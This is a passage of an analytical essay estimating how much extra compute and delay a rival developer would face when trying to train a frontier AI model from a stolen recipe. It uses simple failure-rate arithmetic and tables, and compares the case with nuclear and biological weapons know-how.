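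Other faults appear only when the whole cluster is running. An agent can't test its ideas about these faults without using the whole cluster, and it may do harm by changing settings that were fine. In Anthropic's speed test, the agent could see from a score within minutes whether a change had worked. An engineer watching a loss spike has no such score and may not know for days whether waiting was right.

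Stolen logs would be of limited help with these decisions because they record only what happened after the choice the team made. If the team rolled back 2,000 steps, the log can't show whether the run would have recovered by itself. An agent with the saved checkpoints could test this by resuming from the same point and letting the run continue, but each try would occupy the whole cluster, and checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model are far harder to steal than text.

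## The cost and delay of a first attempt from leaked documents

A rival whose first run fails can fix the fault and train again if it has the time and the chips. The setback from missing know-how therefore depends on how often attempts fail, how much compute each failure wastes and how long each repair takes. Nobody has measured these for a stolen recipe, but some arithmetic shows which matter most.

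### Counting failed attempts

Let s be the chance that one full-scale attempt succeeds, f the share of the planned run that a failed attempt wastes, and d the days of debugging after each failure. Suppose for now that s is the same every time. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − s, the chance of at least two is (1 − s)², and so on. The average number of failures before a success is the sum of these chances:

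(1 − s) + (1 − s)² + (1 − s)³ + … = (1 − s)/s

Each failure wastes f of the planned compute, and the final attempt uses the full amount, so

expected compute = planned compute × [1 + f(1 − s)/s]

Each failure also costs the cluster time that it wasted plus the days of debugging, so

expected delay = (1 − s)/s × (f × run length + d)

The table applies this to a run of 90 days with 14 days of debugging after each failure.

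| Case | s | f | Average failures | Expected compute | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 times the plan | 23 days |
| Unfavourable | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.2 times the plan | 164 days |

If the planned run costs $100 million, the failures add $10 million in the first case and $120 million in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but both values of f are not far from real ones. SmolLM3's failed launch used about 9% of the planned tokens, and Marin discarded a stage that was about 17% of its finished 32-billion-parameter run.

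Rivals' results would vary widely around these averages. When s is 0.2, about 41% of rivals would fail at least four times, and about one in nine would fail ten times or more, which would take at least 410 days.

Most of the delay in the favourable case is debugging, so a monitor that caught every fault instantly would only cut it from 23 days to 14. In the unfavourable case, wasted cluster time accounts for 108 of the 164 days. Noticing failures sooner (cutting f from 0.3 to 0.1) would bring that delay down to 92 days, whereas preventing more of them (raising s from 0.2 to 0.5) would bring it down to 41. On these numbers, preventing failures helps the rival more than noticing them sooner.

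### Learning, and failures that nobody notices

Assuming a fixed chance of success, s, is too pessimistic, because engineers learn from each failure. If s starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 with every attempt, the fifth attempt is certain to succeed. The average number of failures then falls from 4 to 1.5, compute falls to about 1.45 times the plan, and the delay falls to 62 days. Much of the extra compute and delay in the unfavourable case therefore comes from assuming that the rival learns nothing.

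The formulas are also too optimistic because they treat every run as either a success or a failure, when a team may accept a model that is worse than it should be without noticing. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, they found that models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, which gives some idea of how large such a shortfall could be.

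Mistakes explain only part of that figure, because some models specialise in other tasks and developers tune some more than others. But if one company's models vary this much, a rival could easily waste half its compute without noticing anything odd.

Their results can also be used to estimate the loss. They find that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a score, ln(score / (1 − score)), by 0.79, so doubling the compute adds about 0.24. A model that should have scored 60% would score about 54% if its training were only half as efficient. A rival that accepted 54% would in effect have wasted half its compute, but the attempt would still count as a success under the formulas.

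### Pilot runs and monitoring

The share of the run that a failure wastes depends on when the team notices the fault and how far back it has to go:

f = (day the team notices − day of the last sound checkpoint) / run length

Suppose a fault appears on day 20 of a 90-day run and the engineers notice it on day 29. If they have a sound checkpoint from day 18, they lose 11 days and f is 11/90, or 12%. If the fault was there from the beginning, no checkpoint is sound, so they lose all 29 days and f is 32%. Monitoring helps the team notice faults sooner, and pilot runs find some of them before the main run starts.

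OpenAI used both for GPT-4.5. In the conversation that Lockwood quotes, staff mention "a number of very large de-risking runs" and systems that could tell a hardware fault from corrupted data or a bug in the training code. They also describe the loss on unseen text as predictable. If pilots with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the planned compute reach losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, for example, the full run should reach about 2.0, and engineers can look for a fault as soon as the loss rises above the predicted curve.

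The test text has to be new to the model, because memorised passages will make the model look better than it is. OpenAI's staff said their best test text was the company's internal code, which they knew was not on the internet. A rival could test its model on its own private files.

Pilots like these use about 11% of the planned compute. Suppose a rival in the unfavourable case uses 10% on them, and this raises s from 0.2 to 0.3 and cuts f from 0.3 to 0.1. Expected compute, including the pilots, falls from 2.2 times the plan to 1.33. The delay falls from 164 days to about 63, including nine days for the pilots.

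Pilots can't find every problem. Solar Open's storage bottleneck appeared only at about 60 servers. A bug that is present in every pilot, like SmolLM3's repeated random seed, also distorts the prediction, so the full run will match the prediction and look healthy. Sensitive monitoring can cause unnecessary delays, since about half of the signals that worried OpenAI's staff turned out to be harmless. At that rate, a team that stopped for three days at each of ten such signals would lose 15 days to false alarms.

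### What each level of leak would change

Each level of leak should prevent different failures. The values of s, f and d below, again for a 90-day run, are guesses meant only to show the direction and rough size of the effect.

| Level of leak | Failures it should prevent | s | f | d (days) | Compute, compared with the plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of methods | Designs that do not work at this size | 0.2 | 0.3 | 14 | 2.2 times | 164 days |
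| Full specification | Loss spikes from badly chosen settings, poor data proportions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14 | 1.7 times | 96 days |
| Code repository | Bugs that the original team had fixed, rounding faults, slow recovery | 0.5 | 0.2 | 14 | 1.2 times | 32 days |
| Run records | Repeats of failed experiments, faults that go unnoticed for weeks | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 1.04 times | 7 days |

A summary can give the rival the methods but leave out much of what makes them work. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, which its author drafted largely with an AI model, says that DeepMind's Gopher matched two later open models on one benchmark with about a tenth of their compute. It adds that no method described in Gopher's paper obviously explains the gap. This is one benchmark and a weak source, but it fits the result of the ByteDance group that started with DeepSeek's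 published method and fell 17 points short.

The value of s for a full specification may be too generous, since Meta had nearly all of GPT-3's settings and still abandoned eleven runs of OPT-175B. But Meta stopped several of them early, so the failures wasted little.

The repository should raise s by more than the specification does, because it contains fixes that nobody thought to describe. Run records could raise s by as much again, since the rival can avoid choices that have already failed. They also lower f by providing a correct loss curve for comparison, and lower d by providing a searchable history of earlier faults.

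Run records also reduce the number of experiments a rival has to run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly because they have to test whether a method still works at larger sizes. Cottier assumed that a project like GPT-3 used about three times the compute of its final run. On that assumption, even the worst case in the table costs less than developing the recipe from scratch.

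### Different chips, missing data and an old recipe

All of this assumes that the rival can run the recipe as written. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with less compute catch up with the leaders, assuming, as its main simplification, that efficiency improvements reach everyone. The paper acknowledges that some may not, either because a company keeps them secret or because they suit only its own combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. If the rival has different chips, much of a repository may be too specific to the original company's setup to use. The rival would lose the rounding fixes and the tuned recovery software, so s would fall and d would rise. In the worst case, the repository would be little more useful than the specification, and the expected delay would rise from 32 days back towards 96.

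Missing data mainly raises f. A rival that trains on other text can't tell whether a higher loss comes from a bug or from the text, so it will notice faults later. Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, lists training data and "algorithmic secrets", which include recipes, as assets that a thief might have to steal separately (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). In 2023 an intruder reached OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how it developed its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers.

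A rival can also replace some of the missing data by distillation. Toner cites Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. She says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't copy a whole model, and that public information doesn't show how much the three companies gained from it.

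An old recipe still works, but it needs more compute than a current one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two later estimates of 6 and 7.5 months. At the slowest of these rates, a recipe that is t months old needs 2^(t/8) times as much compute as a current one for the same result, which is 2.8 times as much after one year and 8 times after two.

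The rival could make up for this by enlarging the old model or adding newer methods. Both change the recipe, which lowers s, as Marin found when it enlarged its 8-billion-parameter model and left out one normalisation step.

### Published estimates of the delay

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long a rival would need to get a stolen training recipe working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that theft could "compress years of AI progress", and they deliberately give no figure for any particular theft. Other published figures measure something else.

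The largest claim comes from xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, which alleges that the files he took could save competitors "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". As the plaintiff, xAI had every reason to choose a high figure. The complaint also says that xAI became a leading AI company within two years of entering the market. Another company with as much money and talent is therefore unlikely to save much more than two years, and it would save less if the files needed adapting.

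Forecasts of AI competition usually assume that a stolen idea works immediately. The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, says that China would gain as much from American algorithmic secrets as from a computing cluster at least ten times larger. If compute needs halve every eight months, a tenfold gain equals about 27 months of progress. The essay contrasts an American lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months if secrets or weights leak. If the shorter lead is read as the thief's delay, it falls between the repository and specification rows of the table, but the essay gives no separate reason for that figure.

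The essay does hint at the missing step. It estimates that only dozens of people need to know the details of a breakthrough, while more know the basic idea. It also compares AI companies to trading firms, where staff say an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to wipe out the firm's advantage. But that competitor would already have a working trading system, whereas a rival making its first comparable model would have no equivalent.

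Security researchers sometimes measure secrets by size. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, written to accompany the AI 2027 scenario, ranks each month's research findings by usefulness and asks how well a company could protect the top 10 kilobytes. Each of his five security levels allows the company to lose at most one kilobyte, roughly 170 words, and the levels differ only in how capable the attacker is. He thinks about 1,000 employees could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. A leak of that size matches the summary of methods, which leaves most of the work still to be done. He assumes that Chinese developers are about six months behind, but that is a general lag, not an estimate of how long a thief would take to apply what it stole.

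Buck Shlegeris estimated that access to one company's private information was worth as much as seeing public knowledge from two and a half months in the future. He warns that the same period would contain far more if progress sped up, so the figure isn't a fixed measure of delay. A commenter on his post argued that passive access to a company's findings teaches less than running experiments and choosing the next one based on the results. The same objection applies to stolen run records, which would show a rival how other people's experiments ended but would not teach it how to choose them.

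### The comparison with weapons and laboratory work

Recorded delays in nuclear and biological work range from months to decades, but they are relevant only as far as training a model resembles that work. Five features help to judge how closely it does.

| Feature | Training run | Nuclear weapon | Biological work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team rewind a failed attempt? | Yes, if a checkpoint is older than the fault | No, the test destroys the device | Partly: frozen stock survives, but the failed batch does not |
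| Does a failure leave measurements? | Yes, at every step | Yes, but the device is gone | Often too few to find the cause |
| Can someone copy the artefact exactly? | Yes, both code and data | No, each part has its own flaws | No, living material changes |
| Does the material vary from site to site? | Little, with the same chips and data | Somewhat, such as plutonium from different reactors | A great deal |
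| Is there an open community? | Yes, with public software, logbooks and mobile staff | Very little for weapon design | Yes for civilian methods, no for weapons |

Training looks easier to copy on every row. Exact copying probably matters most, because it transfers details that nobody noticed, like the length of the wire in Collins's laser study. Rewinding matters too, since engineers with a checkpoint can test several explanations of the same failure, while a weapons team can't explode the same device again with one part changed.

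An open community gradually turns personal skill into products. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but laboratories elsewhere often couldn't build one without someone who had worked there. Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Today companies can buy an accelerator for industrial use. Training software has partly made the same change, and much faster. A thief gets less help from the community than an honest newcomer, because asking about stolen code might expose the theft, but the thief can still ask about the public software that the code is built on.

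Like weapons tests, full-scale runs are few, expensive and slow. One cluster can complete only about four 90-day runs a year, and a fault may take weeks to show. Epoch AI suggests that companies with the largest runs tend to keep to proven recipes because failures cost more as runs grow. Even the original engineers may therefore have seen only a handful of full-scale runs, which would make the experience the rival lacks rare but also fairly limited.

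Weapons laboratories could run few nuclear tests, so they worked on predicting the results. Dennis reports that 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests checked the designers' computer programs rather than a particular weapon. The large pilot runs before GPT-4.5 had a similar purpose. If the comparison holds, a rival's first full-scale run is most likely to succeed after many smaller ones, just as most countries did partial experiments before their first nuclear test. Livermore's failures also support this, since its designers had the documents but tried something new.

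### Barrier or tax

On the first of two readings of this evidence, missing know-how is a barrier. The engineers' judgement isn't in the files, the rival can't recover it by trying again, and s stays close to zero. If s were 0.02, with f at 0.3 and 14 days of debugging, the rival would on average fail 49 times, use almost 16 times the planned compute and finish five and a half years late. The best support for this reading is the Soviet anthrax transfer, probably to Stepnogorsk, in which competent staff with 400 pages of documents failed until the developers joined them.

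On the second reading, missing know-how only adds expense and delay. Dennis reaches this conclusion about nuclear weapons and adds that the delay gives governments time to think and act. The Soviet copy of the American bomb supports this reading, as does OPT-175B, which Meta finished despite its abandoned runs. The importance of compute also supports it, because the rival is assumed to have compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute. Across all their models, company-specific methods explain 14–18% of the differences, and those methods include good data and the use of stronger models as teachers.

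Their evidence lacks the cases needed to test the barrier reading. The data cover only models that developers released, so runs that failed for good are missing. Nearly all the large models also came from companies with experienced staff, so the 14–18% isn't evidence of what happens to a team with none.

Whether failed attempts are a tax or a barrier also depends on whether the rival can afford them. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a rival that can afford n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In the unfavourable case, a budget of 1.6 times the planned compute covers two failures and a full run, which gives a 49% chance of success. A budget of 2.2 times the plan, the average cost of reaching a success, covers four failures and a full run, but the rival would still run out of compute about a third of the time. In the favourable case, a budget of 1.2 times the plan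 covers two failures and a full run, which gives an 88% chance.

For the rival assumed here, with ample compute and competent engineers, the evidence better supports the view that working without the original engineers adds cost and delay but doesn't prevent success. No such team is known to have had at least a full specification and given up because it could not make the recipe work. The delay can still decide a race. If compute needs halve every eight months, a developer with a current recipe needs only about 63% as much compute after 164 days for the same result. A rival that only wants to match the model in the documents can tolerate that delay, but one that wants to overtake the original company would start its next run about five months behind.
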